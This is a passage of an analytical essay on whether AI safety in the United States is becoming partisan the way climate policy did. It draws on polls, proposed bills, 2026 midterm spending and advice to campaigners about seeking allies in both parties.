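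Recent American figures support much of this argument. Wind, solar and storage made up 87% of the generating capacity added from 2023 to 2025, and *Taking Stock 2026* finds that renewables can compete with gas in many parts of the country without subsidies. In 2025, under a president hostile to renewables, companies installed a record amount of storage and the second-largest amount ever of large-scale solar (Kolus, King and colleagues 2026).

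But part of that boom was a rush to claim tax credits before they expired. Jenkins and colleagues estimate that the 2025 law will reduce the country's clean electricity generation in 2035 by 820 terawatt-hours, more than its nuclear plants produce today. Low costs have reduced but not eliminated the damage from the split.

Deadlock would do more harm when a problem has no cheap technical remedy, because companies would have to keep paying for something they would prefer not to do. Climate change includes some problems of this kind. Kolus and colleagues expect emissions from power plants to fall by 24–48% between 2025 and 2040 under current policy. For industry, where clean alternatives are often expensive, they expect anything from a 4% fall to a 15% rise. This contrast is consistent with the argument, although technology is not the only difference, since the industrial range also depends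 heavily on oil and gas production and economic growth.

Campaigners have also tried to avoid the partisan split by promoting energy efficiency without mentioning the climate. *Melting the Polarization Around Climate Change Politics* (Jaffe, 2018) reports that the average American electric utility's efficiency programmes saved only 0.89% of electricity a year, far too little to solve the climate problem.

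### Whether one law is enough

An alliance with one party is most useful when a single victory can bring a lasting result. A party that governs for two years can fund a vaccine's development or create a national park, and its opponents may find the result hard or unpopular to undo. The alliance is less useful when the cause depends on a law that works only while officials enforce it.

Climate policy falls between these cases. Carbon dioxide accumulates in the air, so every ton that a temporary policy prevents is a lasting gain. But temporary protection against a single disaster can be worth nothing, as when a new government cancels strict dam inspections and the dam then fails.

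In another article on Skocpol's report, Grist argues that a partial health reform still helped patients, whereas a weak carbon price might not help much because time to limit warming is running out. The short time left makes waiting for a compromise more harmful, but it also makes a law less useful if the next Congress repeals it.

### How long a policy must last

Jaffe, who worked as an environmental lawyer for more than a decade, argues that emissions have to fall for decades while governments change, so campaigners need a coalition that can work with whoever is in power. Lasting policy matters even more for investments, because a company deciding whether to build a power plant that will run for 40 years has to consider the next ten presidential elections.

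A weaker policy can therefore achieve more than a stronger one if it lasts longer. Suppose a law backed by one party prevents 10 million tons of emissions a year but is in force only half the time, while a law backed by both parties prevents 6 million tons every year. Over 20 years, the one-party law prevents 100 million tons and the shared law 120 million. But if the parties need eight years to agree on the shared law, it prevents only 72 million tons in those 20 years.

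The choice thus depends on whether the other party is willing to make a deal. By 2022 few Republicans were, and Democrats would probably have gained nothing by waiting. This does not show that the split itself helped environmentalists. Once a cause has lost one party's support, relying on the other may be its best remaining option, even if it would have done better with both.

### Whether other countries must join

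One party can pass a budget law with 50 senators and the vice president, but neither party is likely to hold the two-thirds of the Senate that a treaty needs. Presidents can join agreements such as Paris without the Senate, but other governments know that the next president may leave, so they have less reason to make concessions in return for an American promise.

For climate change this is a serious weakness, because most emissions come from other countries. That fact also gives opponents an argument against acting alone. The EPA defended the repeal of the vehicle standards by arguing that regulating vehicle emissions would be "futile".

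A cause that needs a treaty can sometimes succeed despite a partisan split. The Senate approved the Kigali Amendment, which extended the ozone treaty to some greenhouse gases, a few weeks after passing the Inflation Reduction Act on a party-line vote. But the amendment did not require a major industry to shrink.

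## How far AI safety has become politically aligned

AI safety may need laws that outlast a president and agreements with rival governments, so losing one party's support could set it back as much as the same loss set back climate policy. By December 2026, Republican and Democratic voters differed little over whether advanced AI is dangerous, but they had begun to divide over how fast companies should build it and, more sharply, over whom to trust with it.

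### From an open letter to rival bills

The first well-known quarrel over AI safety was among researchers. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes the angry response from researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as biased hiring software. These critics said the letter dwelt on speculative dangers while companies were already hurting people. They also said that AI safety attracted money and officials' attention that should have gone to existing harms, and that people in the field came from too narrow a social background to speak for everyone. Safety researchers replied that the critics dismissed the risk of uncontrollable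 AI without good arguments, and often with insults.

Bristow and colleagues traced much of the quarrel to a factual disagreement about how likely people are to lose control of AI. They also found that both camps distrusted technology companies and supported many of the same rules. Citing climate change and COVID-19, they warned that sorting researchers into two hostile groups would make it harder to deal with either kind of harm.

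The two camps did not correspond to the two parties. But bias and inequality were already Democratic causes, so a politician could call all AI regulation left-wing by treating it as one package. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made this easier because it both required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government and told agencies to prevent discrimination by algorithms. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, saying it imposed "Radical Leftwing Ideas", and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

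The next dispute divided Republicans. In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year pause on state AI laws to the same tax and spending bill that cut clean energy credits. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment by Republican Marsha Blackburn and Democrat Maria Cantwell to remove the pause. Senators disagreed more than the 99–1 count implies. Blackburn had been negotiating a shorter pause with Ted Cruz, the original pause's main Republican supporter, and when their deal collapsed even Cruz voted for removal. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, continuing the White House's effort to limit those laws even though almost every Republican senator had voted to remove the pause.

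Early in 2026 the administration also clashed with Anthropic, the AI company most closely associated with safety. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute was about how the military may use AI, not whether people could lose control of it, but voters who heard about it would have seen a Republican president punishing a company for its safety rules.

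*The strongest AI bills yet*, published in December 2026 by the AI policy news outlet Transformer, describes three major proposals before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Democrats introduced two of them, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. The third, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft and has one Republican backer. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, reports that John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar are leading a narrower plan to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them.

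### What voters of each party think

The partisan gap in polls about AI varies widely with the question, and it is small on questions about the danger itself. In a 2025 survey described in Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said AI will threaten the future of humanity. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a September survey of 1,007 likely voters, large majorities of both parties prioritised safety over innovation.

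The same month, Politico asked people to imagine that they were developing AI and began to see signs that it could destroy humanity. Most said they would stop and "hope that other labs see the same signs and also decide to stop", as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified*. Wilkins infers that a candidate who opposed AI would easily beat one who supported it. The answers do not support that inference, because people who say they would stop work in an imaginary laboratory may not want the government to halt real ones.

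The parties differ more over the speed of development, though majorities of both told AP-NORC that AI in the United States is developing too quickly, rather than too slowly or at about the right pace (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The table adds results from a June 2026 AI Policy Institute poll, covered in Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI*, and from Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026).

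| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will threaten the future of humanity | 60% | 53% | 7 | Cobb County Courier |
| Prioritise safety over innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 | *Trump and AI* |
| Would stop work on AI after seeing signs that it could destroy humanity | 66% | 55% | 11 | Wilkins |
| Government should formally review the most advanced models before release | 76% | 64% | 12 | Miami Herald |
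| Oppose new data centres in their own area | 57% | 38% | 19 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 | Labow |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 4% | 40% | 36 | *Trump and AI* |

The smallest gaps may be due to sampling error. If about 350 supporters of each party answered *Trump and AI*, the margin of error for the difference between the parties would be around 6 points. All the gaps in the table are narrower than the current ones over the cause of global warming, and most are closer to the 14-point gap between the parties in worry about warming in 2000.

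In the AP-NORC poll, Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to say that keeping AI under human control and protecting workers should be high priorities. Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and to competing with countries such as China, while Democrats gave more weight to limiting environmental harm (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

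Concern about China affects opinion on AI most when a poll question asks people to weigh competition with China against safety. In Politico's September poll, 63% of people saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split over whether to accept falling behind other countries to reduce that risk. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) notes that Trump voters in particular wanted to keep the lead. A voter can consistently fear AI and want to keep the lead if they think a dangerous technology would be more dangerous under China's control. This is a disagreement about the remedy, like the senators' objection to the Kyoto treaty.

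In May 2026, Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* reported that about three-quarters of Trump's voters wanted either strict regulation of AI or broad principles for companies to follow, while only 13% thought the government should leave AI to the market.

Voters have not settled on either party as the one they trust on AI. In April, a Fox News (2026) poll put Democrats ahead by 51% to 46%, within the margin of error. In mid-September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant Democratic lead. When AP-NORC let people choose neither party, 39% did, while 23% preferred Democrats and 21% Republicans. The other polls probably conflict because people with no firm view had to pick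 a side.

### Whether the gap is growing

Supporters of the two parties have been changing places on three questions that Pew has repeated. The first row is from *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025), and the others are from *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (Pew Research Center, 2026).

| Answer | Earlier | Later |
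|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Democrats 46%, Republicans 59% (2023) | Democrats 51%, Republicans 50% (2025) |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | Democrats 54%, Republicans 70% (2024) | Democrats 74%, Republicans 61% (2026) |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Democrats 59%, Republicans 60% (2024) | Democrats 65%, Republicans 53% (2026) |

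The partisan gap in general concern about AI shrank from 13 points to 1 because Democrats became more concerned and Republicans less. It may therefore reopen, with Democrats as the more concerned party. The gap on environmental spending similarly closed in the 1980s before a much wider one opened in the 1990s. Pew's national total does not reflect these opposing shifts, because it stayed between 50% and 52% from 2023 to 2026 (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

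Opinions of particular companies have moved in the same direction. The Washington Times reports that OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in the 2024 Axios Harris survey of corporate reputations, and 12 points higher in 2026. In the same survey, 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, so the newspaper exaggerates when it says that Democrats now have almost no favourable view of AI companies. Anthropic, which the survey included for the first time, had a gap of only 1 point, even after its dispute with the Pentagon.

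The change of president is the simplest explanation for the partisan gap. *Support for AI Development* (2024), a project that surveys people daily, found Republicans more supportive of AI development than Democrats from December 2024, the month after Trump's election. It suggests that people's support for a powerful new technology depends on how much power their own party has. If so, much of the gap could reverse under a Democratic president, as the gap in trust in the CDC did when the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. However, the president does not run AI companies, so a loss of trust in those companies may last longer. This would be easier to judge if the same surveys had covered more than one change of president.

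Evidence from several countries suggests that ideology does not yet determine people's views on regulating AI. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, had 14,239 people in seven countries compare pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. People chose proposals that prioritised safety 12 percentage points more often than ones that favoured innovation. Whether they placed themselves on the left or the right made no detectable difference to which proposals they preferred or to how strongly they supported regulation. On climate change, by contrast, Pew found the left more worried than the right in all 14 countries where it measured ideology. But Lundgren and Tallberg combined the seven countries for this comparison, which could have hidden a moderate divide in the United States.

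### The factions inside each party

*The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a range of competing voices rather than two opposing sides. Both parties also contain competing voices.

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the toughest measures. Basu reports that they want to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), pause advanced AI development and imprison violators for up to 20 years. Other Democrats have made more conventional proposals. Senator Ruben Gallego wants a bipartisan committee with the power to demand evidence, and Senator Chris Van Hollen wants OpenAI to submit its models to federal safety reviews. Barack Obama has privately urged the party to make AI a priority, but by September its leaders had not agreed on a policy.

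Republicans disagree about the basic direction of AI policy. Trump wants companies to build faster, with less regulation, to beat China. When the heads of several leading AI companies called for a slower pace in September, Trump blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that companies worried about the pace could slow themselves down. House Speaker Mike Johnson agreed, but proposed a summit with the companies to work out a common approach.

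Other Republicans take the warnings more seriously. Senator Josh Hawley is investigating AI's "existential risk". Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that companies can build it safely. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said that a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, showed the need to slow down.

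These factions agree on some policies for different reasons. Sanders and Bannon distrust the power of large technology companies, while safety researchers mainly fear losing control of the technology. They can cooperate on a ban or a moratorium, but they could disagree about a proposal that made AI safer by licensing only a few large companies.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

The 2026 election was the first general election in which groups concerned with AI spent heavily. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a Higher Ground Institute guide, puts spending by these groups' political committees up to November 6 at $72.3 million, based on figures from Transformer's campaign finance tracker. Industry-aligned groups spent $27.9 million, while safety and populist groups together spent $44.4 million.

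The labels are misleading, because AI companies and their employees paid for much of the campaign on both sides. The main industry network, Leading the Future, wants one federal law to replace state rules. It received large donations from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the non-profit at the centre of a rival network that wants binding rules for leading laboratories. The populist groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, care more about who controls AI, and aim to embarrass any candidate who accepts the industry's money.

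Both of the larger networks had separate arms for Democrats and Republicans, and they did not always back the candidates one might expect. In Florida's 25th district, Public First backed the Republican, Scott Singer, while Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won. In Michigan, a group that supports the AI industry spent about $1 million on Rogers, despite his call to slow down.

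Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races that Gage says it chose. Public First's main Democratic candidates won, and most of its Republicans lost. Gage also credits the populists with beating all 11 of their targets, but the list contains only ten people. Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, is counted twice because both groups opposed him.

These results are weak evidence of whether voters rewarded candidates for their views on AI. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so spending against Republicans over almost any issue would have looked successful. An NBC exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), a poll from early summer, found that only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Interest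 probably grew between the two polls, but people also call many things important when asked about each one directly.

Local votes on data centres are better evidence, because people were voting on the projects themselves. The industry lost 40 of 41 such votes across ten states. But voters may have been worried about electricity bills, water or noise, and someone can oppose a data centre nearby while wanting companies to build more powerful AI elsewhere.

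The election could still affect how voters see AI safety. Public First sought allies in both parties, but because Democrats had a good year, it ended up with more Democratic allies than Republican ones. If those Democratic members now lead the campaign for new laws, voters could come to associate AI safety with their party, partly because the issue's first big election happened to fall in a good year for Democrats. That would be an early accident like those in Macy and colleagues' experiments.

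### Which mechanisms are at work

Alliances with a party are partly in place. Tomorrow Together has a leader who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Guardrails Alliance draws on teachers' unions, which have long belonged to the Democratic coalition. The populists want Democrats to become known as the party that stands up to AI companies. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Democratic politicians are already testing this message. Public First, by contrast, has kept spending money to win Republican allies, whom Heninger says environmentalists failed to seek. The populists' success may weaken that effort, because voters who hear about AI in campaign ads may not distinguish one group from another.

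AI safety faces organised opposition. Leading the Future finished the election with more than $20 million unspent and has promised to continue into 2028. Its members also have a government that shares their main goals, unlike the fossil fuel companies that organised against climate policy under Clinton. So far the network has concentrated on elections rather than on building up a rival group of scientists. It has less need for one because many independent researchers already doubt that AI could escape human control. The critics in AI ethics reached that view without the industry's help, and they support regulation for other reasons.

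Party cues are mixed. Trump's message is consistent and receives heavy coverage, but Republicans who follow the news also hear from Hawley and Bannon. Zaller's model suggests that this should slow any division among voters. *How new issues become polarized* found that the legislators it examined supported AI policy across party lines at first, partly because they had no established party position to follow. The possible triggers of division it lists include rival definitions of the problem and disagreement over policy tools. Competition with China is now a rival definition of the problem, and the three bills before Congress have forced a choice of tools.

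Experiments have not settled how strongly such signals affect opinion on AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) tested whether people would excuse deceptive uses of AI by their own party's candidates, but not how they would react to a politician endorsing a safety law. Its survey still shows that views on AI did not simply follow party lines. In a sample of 1,477 people who mostly liked the Republican Party and disliked the Democrats, 41% wanted to pause the development and use of powerful AI. Some had just read about deceptive uses, which may have raised the figure.

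There is little sign of identity-protective reasoning so far. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's overall performance, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% were not sure about it. The two approval ratings should be closer if Republicans treated support for fast AI development as part of loyalty to Trump. In Fox's April poll, Republicans who identify with Trump's movement were only slightly more favourable to AI than Republicans in general (57% to 53%). Democrats show more sign of reacting to the president, as only 4% approve of his AI policy, the same share that approve of his presidency.

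The experts' own conduct is a larger risk than it was for climate scientists, because some of the best-known people in the field run companies or finance campaigns. Amodei and other Anthropic researchers have donated to Public First's committees. A company's warning is more believable when it asks for limits on its own product, because it seems to be acting against its interests. But if the rules would hurt smaller rivals more, the warning could be a way to keep competitors out, as Trump's allies in Silicon Valley allege. In a survey published in May, Anthropic's reputation was nearly the same among Democrats and Republicans, which suggests that this charge had not yet done much to reduce Republicans' trust in it. However, the survey came out before most voters saw the autumn campaign.

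### Where AI differs from climate change

Fossil fuel companies mostly opposed climate policy together until the late 1990s, but AI companies disagreed about regulation from the start of the political fight. One of the largest is paying for a campaign for laws that would regulate it. This makes it harder for a party to present safety laws as an attack on business. It also makes the campaign depend on a company whose interests may change, particularly if a law threatens its income.

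Opponents of environmental rules could warn that the rules would eliminate jobs, but with AI, people fear that the technology itself will. McClain and Park report that 71% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. A politician who wants to slow AI can therefore appeal to the same workers who resisted climate policy. This appeal is stronger among Democrats, 37% of whom worried in the Annenberg survey that they could lose their job or some of their hours because of AI, compared with 21% of Republicans.

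AI experts also agree less about the danger of AI than climate scientists agreed about warming when voters divided over it. Researchers can't yet measure the chance that a future AI system will escape control the way they can measure whether the planet has warmed. A Republican who doubts that danger is therefore not rejecting a settled finding, and less of any partisan gap would count as distrust of science. The uncertainty also makes it easier for each party to find qualified people who support its position, without years of work through think tanks and petitions.

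AI could also become partisan much faster than climate change did. A serious AI accident could divide Americans within weeks, as COVID-19 did. Trump has already told the public that the dangers "won't happen", so Republicans would have to decide quickly whether to believe him or the experts who had warned them.

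## What advice has been drawn, and how well the evidence supports it

Jeffrey Heninger blames the partisan split over the environment on alliances with only one party, and he thinks the most important lesson for AI safety is to have allies in both. Campaigners who wait for a serious AI accident before looking for Republican allies may find that most Republicans have already taken a side. Other writers have added to Heninger's advice, and a few think it is mistaken.

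### Allies in both parties

In AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, Heninger recommends building relationships with congressional staff from both parties and with analysts at liberal and conservative think tanks. Voters have less reason to reject a warning that comes from their own side. Heninger admits that learning too much from one movement is risky.

*Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (Guisinger and Saunders 2016) reports nine survey experiments on topics that included climate change and the rise of China. Even experts linked to the other party could change people's minds when the parties were not far apart, but only messages attributed to a party made a difference on the most polarized topics. This suggests that a field needs partisan allies most after the parties have split over its subject, which is also when allies are hardest to recruit.

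Some Republican voters seem open to AI regulation. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* describes a survey in which Trump voters in Republican states preferred candidates who would regulate AI companies. The institute is conservative, so it has no obvious reason to favor Democrats, but it does campaign for such rules.

Heninger also advises campaigners to keep working with both parties after a split begins. In 1995 only one conservative think tank regularly promoted climate scepticism, and in 2006 Al Gore could have shared his documentary with a Republican such as John McCain. The gap between the parties kept widening for decades, so environmentalists still had Republican support to lose. It is unknown whether more outreach would have kept that support. Outreach also takes time that campaigners could spend elsewhere. The companies and environmental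 groups behind the 2009 climate bill never got the Republican votes they needed in the Senate.

### Bills that both parties can support

Heninger warns against proposing flawed bills, because the energy tax of 1993 and the Kyoto Protocol gave opponents something to rally against. This advice is hard to apply, since people often discover a bill's flaws only after it fails.

State laws on AI give more specific guidance. *How new issues become polarized* describes a 2019 Illinois law that required employers to tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews and to get their consent. It passed with support from both parties. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment that made certain employers report applicants' race, although the amendment carried no penalties. In Idaho, the sponsor of a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial dropped a requirement to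 show that the software was free of bias but kept the requirement to open it to public inspection. The bill won unanimous support.

The same researchers surveyed state legislators and found that 67% of Democrats but 38% of Republicans preferred formal regulation to looser forms of oversight. Only 129 of the 7,355 legislators they contacted took part, so the figures are rough. The researchers warn that agreement on weak rules may be a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans may accept a weak rule to avoid a strong one, while Democrats accept it as a first step, so avoiding division can mean passing laws that do little.

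Moderation does not guarantee success either. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* points to SB 1047, a fairly mild 2024 California bill that covered only very large or expensive models. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it.

A bipartisan bill may also require campaigners to give up something they value. In *The Flood*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht describes a draft that the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published in June 2026. It would have turned the most ambitious state rules on advanced AI into federal law, but also overridden many other state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group connected to the Public First network, ran advertisements against Trahan, including one that showed a vigil for dead children. Leicht fears that such attacks will discourage politicians from seeking compromises. The group expected better terms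 later, and by December Trahan was sponsoring a bill that leaves stronger state laws in place, though Congress has passed neither version.

### Staying on one subject

Heninger thinks environmental groups made themselves look partisan by taking liberal positions on unrelated subjects. Fewer people agree with a group about the environment, abortion and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict than about the environment alone.

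*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay from July 2026, applies this to individuals. It imagines an astronomer who discovers that an asteroid may hit the Earth, then spends her spare time posting about zoning reform, which makes people doubt that she believes in the asteroid. The essay accepts that AI safety has to be political, because the field asks for laws and treaties, but argues against "hobby politics" such as public comments on immigration or housing. It recommends that organisations take no position on unrelated subjects, and that people with more public roles keep quieter about their other causes.

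Experiments support part of this reasoning, since fictional scientists lost credibility when they posted political opinions. But the essay still allows organisations to make endorsements related to AI safety, which may also damage their credibility. When *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden, it cited the pandemic, a subject well within a scientific journal's expertise, yet Trump supporters who read about the endorsement trusted the journal much less. One endorsement of a candidate could do more damage than many posts about an unrelated issue such as housing.

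Another objection came from a reader of the essay, who compared Greta Thunberg with the software campaigner Richard Stallman. Thunberg seemed to the reader to have dropped climate change for other causes. Stallman writes about many subjects but posts about the climate almost every day, so the reader had no doubt that he took it seriously. On this view, campaigners can have several causes as long as they don't neglect the main one. The essay's author replied that every unrelated opinion drives away some potential supporters and gains nothing for AI safety.

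Another reader expected AI safety to divide nationalists from internationalists rather than left from right. The disagreement over competition with China makes this plausible, and keeping quiet about housing or abortion would not help prevent it.

Some AI safety advocates also recommend neither joining AI ethics researchers nor appearing to oppose them. They worry that voters associate work on biased software with the left. In Colorado, a 2021 bill about racial discrimination in insurers' use of AI passed on a party-line vote. A 2022 bill on facial recognition, in which discrimination was one concern among several, won some Republican votes. However, six academics supported the facial recognition bill and none testified on the insurance bill, so the witnesses may have mattered as much as the subject.

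Staying neutral means giving up a possible alliance. Bristow and colleagues found that the two communities support many of the same rules, and *The current AI strategic landscape* describes a chance for them to form a united front. Neutrality is also difficult to demonstrate. In *The Critics are Right*, the progressive technology advocate Catherine Bracy complains that AI safety groups "save their harshest critiques for us".

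### A mass movement or many small groups

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Leicht argued against trying to organise the public around AI safety. In Leicht's view, a mass movement needs a simple demand that stays the same for years, but experts keep changing their minds about which rules would help. Its members also need to see progress, and nobody can see a fall in the risk of extinction. Leicht also expects people who join because of lost jobs or dislike of technology companies to take over such a movement and change its aims.

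Leicht also worries that organising would make genuine support look manufactured. When the Senate rejected the pause on state AI laws in 2025, senators believed that ordinary voters opposed it. If safety groups had paid for the campaign against the pause, its supporters could have dismissed that opposition. Leicht would prefer many small organisations, each representing a particular group, such as Encode, which combines youth advocacy with work on laws against child sexual abuse material.

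Supporters of a movement reply that expert lobbying has produced fragile results. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes that Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. It also describes research by Social Change Lab, which studies protest, on Insulate Britain, a group that blocked major roads. The lab credits the group with drawing attention to home insulation and helping more moderate groups change policy, although the public disliked the group's methods. Leicht answers that radicals help moderates only when people can tell them apart, which is hard if the same donors fund both.

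*Notes from the other existential risk*, by someone who worked on climate change for years, argues that a crisis rarely produces lasting change without a movement to keep up the pressure. It recommends talking about everyday harms, because people worry more about their jobs and children than about rogue AI. That would make a movement larger, but also more likely to drift in the way Leicht predicts.

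Neither side has strong evidence. One insulation campaign is weak evidence about American politics, and no one has built a mass movement for AI safety that could test Leicht's predictions. Small groups also have disadvantages. Leicht concedes that child safety groups and labour unions, which helped defeat the pause on state laws, would never trade those laws for narrow rules on advanced AI.

In *The Flood*, Leicht recommends that a similar variety of groups do the political spending. When only a few organisations represent AI safety, opponents can concentrate their money against them. In a 2026 Democratic primary in New York, Public First and Leading the Future both spent heavily over Alex Bores, a strong supporter of AI safety. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, the favourite from the start. Leicht wants Republicans, moderates and left-wing populists each to hear the case for AI safety from people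 they already trust. This resembles Heninger's advice, except that no single organisation has to please both parties.

### How far to trust industry

Felix de Simone, an organiser at the campaign group PauseAI US who once worked in environmental policy, drew a different lesson from climate change. De Simone told Transformer that "we shouldn't trust industry", because companies such as Exxon misled the public about fossil fuels. De Simone thinks some people in AI safety wrongly treat certain AI companies as the good ones, although all the leading companies are in the same race.

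Companies' behaviour in earlier disputes supports being cautious about working with them, but not refusing to. DuPont resisted limits on CFCs for years, then agreed to stop making them as substitutes became available. In Idaho, a bail industry trade group helped write the law on software used before trial because the software threatened its members' business. Campaigners can work with a company whose interests match theirs without trusting its motives, as long as they expect it to stop cooperating when those interests change.

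If the campaign for AI safety laws shunned business, it would probably lose some Republican support. In the survey of state legislators, Republicans placed much more importance than Democrats on listening to private companies. The campaign would also lose money, since Anthropic is a major donor. But Anthropic's donations let critics say that the campaign serves one company. Campaigners could answer that criticism more easily if they also supported rules that Anthropic opposes.

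### Local issues

Heninger recommends working on local issues because national parties often have no position on them, so neighbours can cooperate whatever their party. But *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which used surveys from 2022 and 2023, found that Republican local officials were less supportive than Democratic ones of regulating the use of AI. The questions were about policy in general, and the same officials might agree about a building project in their own town.

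A campaign on a local issue such as data centres may win many supporters without gaining any for AI safety. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), the share of Americans who oppose new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61% in about four months, and by the summer majorities of both parties were opposed. But the share who said the government regulates AI too little stayed at 68%, which suggests that the people who turned against data centres did not become more worried about AI itself.

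### Whether partisan champions do harm

Most of this advice assumes that a prominent supporter from one party puts off the other. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, garrison (2026) argues instead that when an issue is popular enough, a politician who takes it up gains support and the issue loses none. The post concludes that because AI regulation is now popular, safety campaigners should welcome partisan allies with large audiences.

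The post gives examples from recent politics. Trump retreated on tariffs and on what the post calls the "Minneapolis occupation" after intense partisan criticism, because both policies were unpopular. Republican criticism of Biden's unpopular handling of the border did not make him want a looser policy. When Bernie Sanders came out against Flock cameras, which record passing cars, many right-wing social media users said they agreed with him despite disliking him.

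Trump and Biden were responding to political pressure, whereas research on out-party cues measures what voters believe. Democrats could therefore force Trump to change a policy while making Republican voters more suspicious of the people who asked for the change. The posts about Flock cameras do concern opinion, but nobody counted the people who changed their minds in the other direction without saying so.

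Popularity did not protect environmentalism either. Environmental spending was popular in both parties in 1990, but Republican support later collapsed. A defender of the post might reply that popularity protects an issue only if people also care strongly about it. It is unclear whether voters care that much about AI, because polls in 2026 differed widely on how much it mattered to them.

Data centres provide better evidence for the post's argument than its own examples. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reports that in late 2025 Sanders became the first member of Congress to support a moratorium on building data centres. By August 2026, the Republican nominees for senator in Michigan and governor in Pennsylvania supported pauses. Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican nominee for governor of Ohio, also called for a moratorium, according to OPB's *Data centers are a political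 issue crossing party lines* (2026). Opposition also grew among Republican voters. The table compares the Annenberg surveys with Politico polls reported in Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026).

| Oppose a new data centre nearby | Early 2026 | Summer 2026 | Change in gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Republicans (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 57% and 38% | 69% and 54% | 19 to 15 |
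| Harris voters and Trump voters (Washington Examiner) | 33% and 26% | 53% and 33% | 7 to 20 |

Sanders evidently did not stop Republicans from turning against data centres. But polls conflict on whether the gap between the parties shrank or grew, so he may have slowed the change among Republicans. Much of the shift also came before he could have had much influence. Change Research (2026) found that national support for building data centres fell from 65% in March 2025 to 45% that December. People could see data centres being built and feared higher electricity bills, but they have no similar way to see the risk of an AI system escaping control.

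Another Politico poll suggests that politicians' names still affect opinion on AI. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) reports that 49% of Harris voters supported building more data centres in January 2026, but only 28% did when the question described the plan as a push by Trump to develop AI. Harris voters seem to have reacted to Trump's name, but the longer question also mentioned AI models, which may have lowered support on its own. Support fell by the same 21 points, from 36% to 15%, among people who had not decided how to vote in the midterms.

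Merkley and Stecula found evidence of a backlash over climate science, which Republicans already doubted more than Democrats did. But the post's claim is about issues that both parties' supporters favour. An experiment could test both ideas by showing people the same AI safety proposal with an endorsement from either Sanders or the Republican senator Josh Hawley, from both, or from neither. It would also need other proposals, some popular and some unpopular. If the post is right, Sanders's name should lower Republican support for the unpopular proposals but not for the popular ones. About 1,600 Republicans would have to read each version to give an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 5 percentage points. Researchers should also ask the same people months later whether they trust AI researchers, because trust could fall even if support for a proposal did not.

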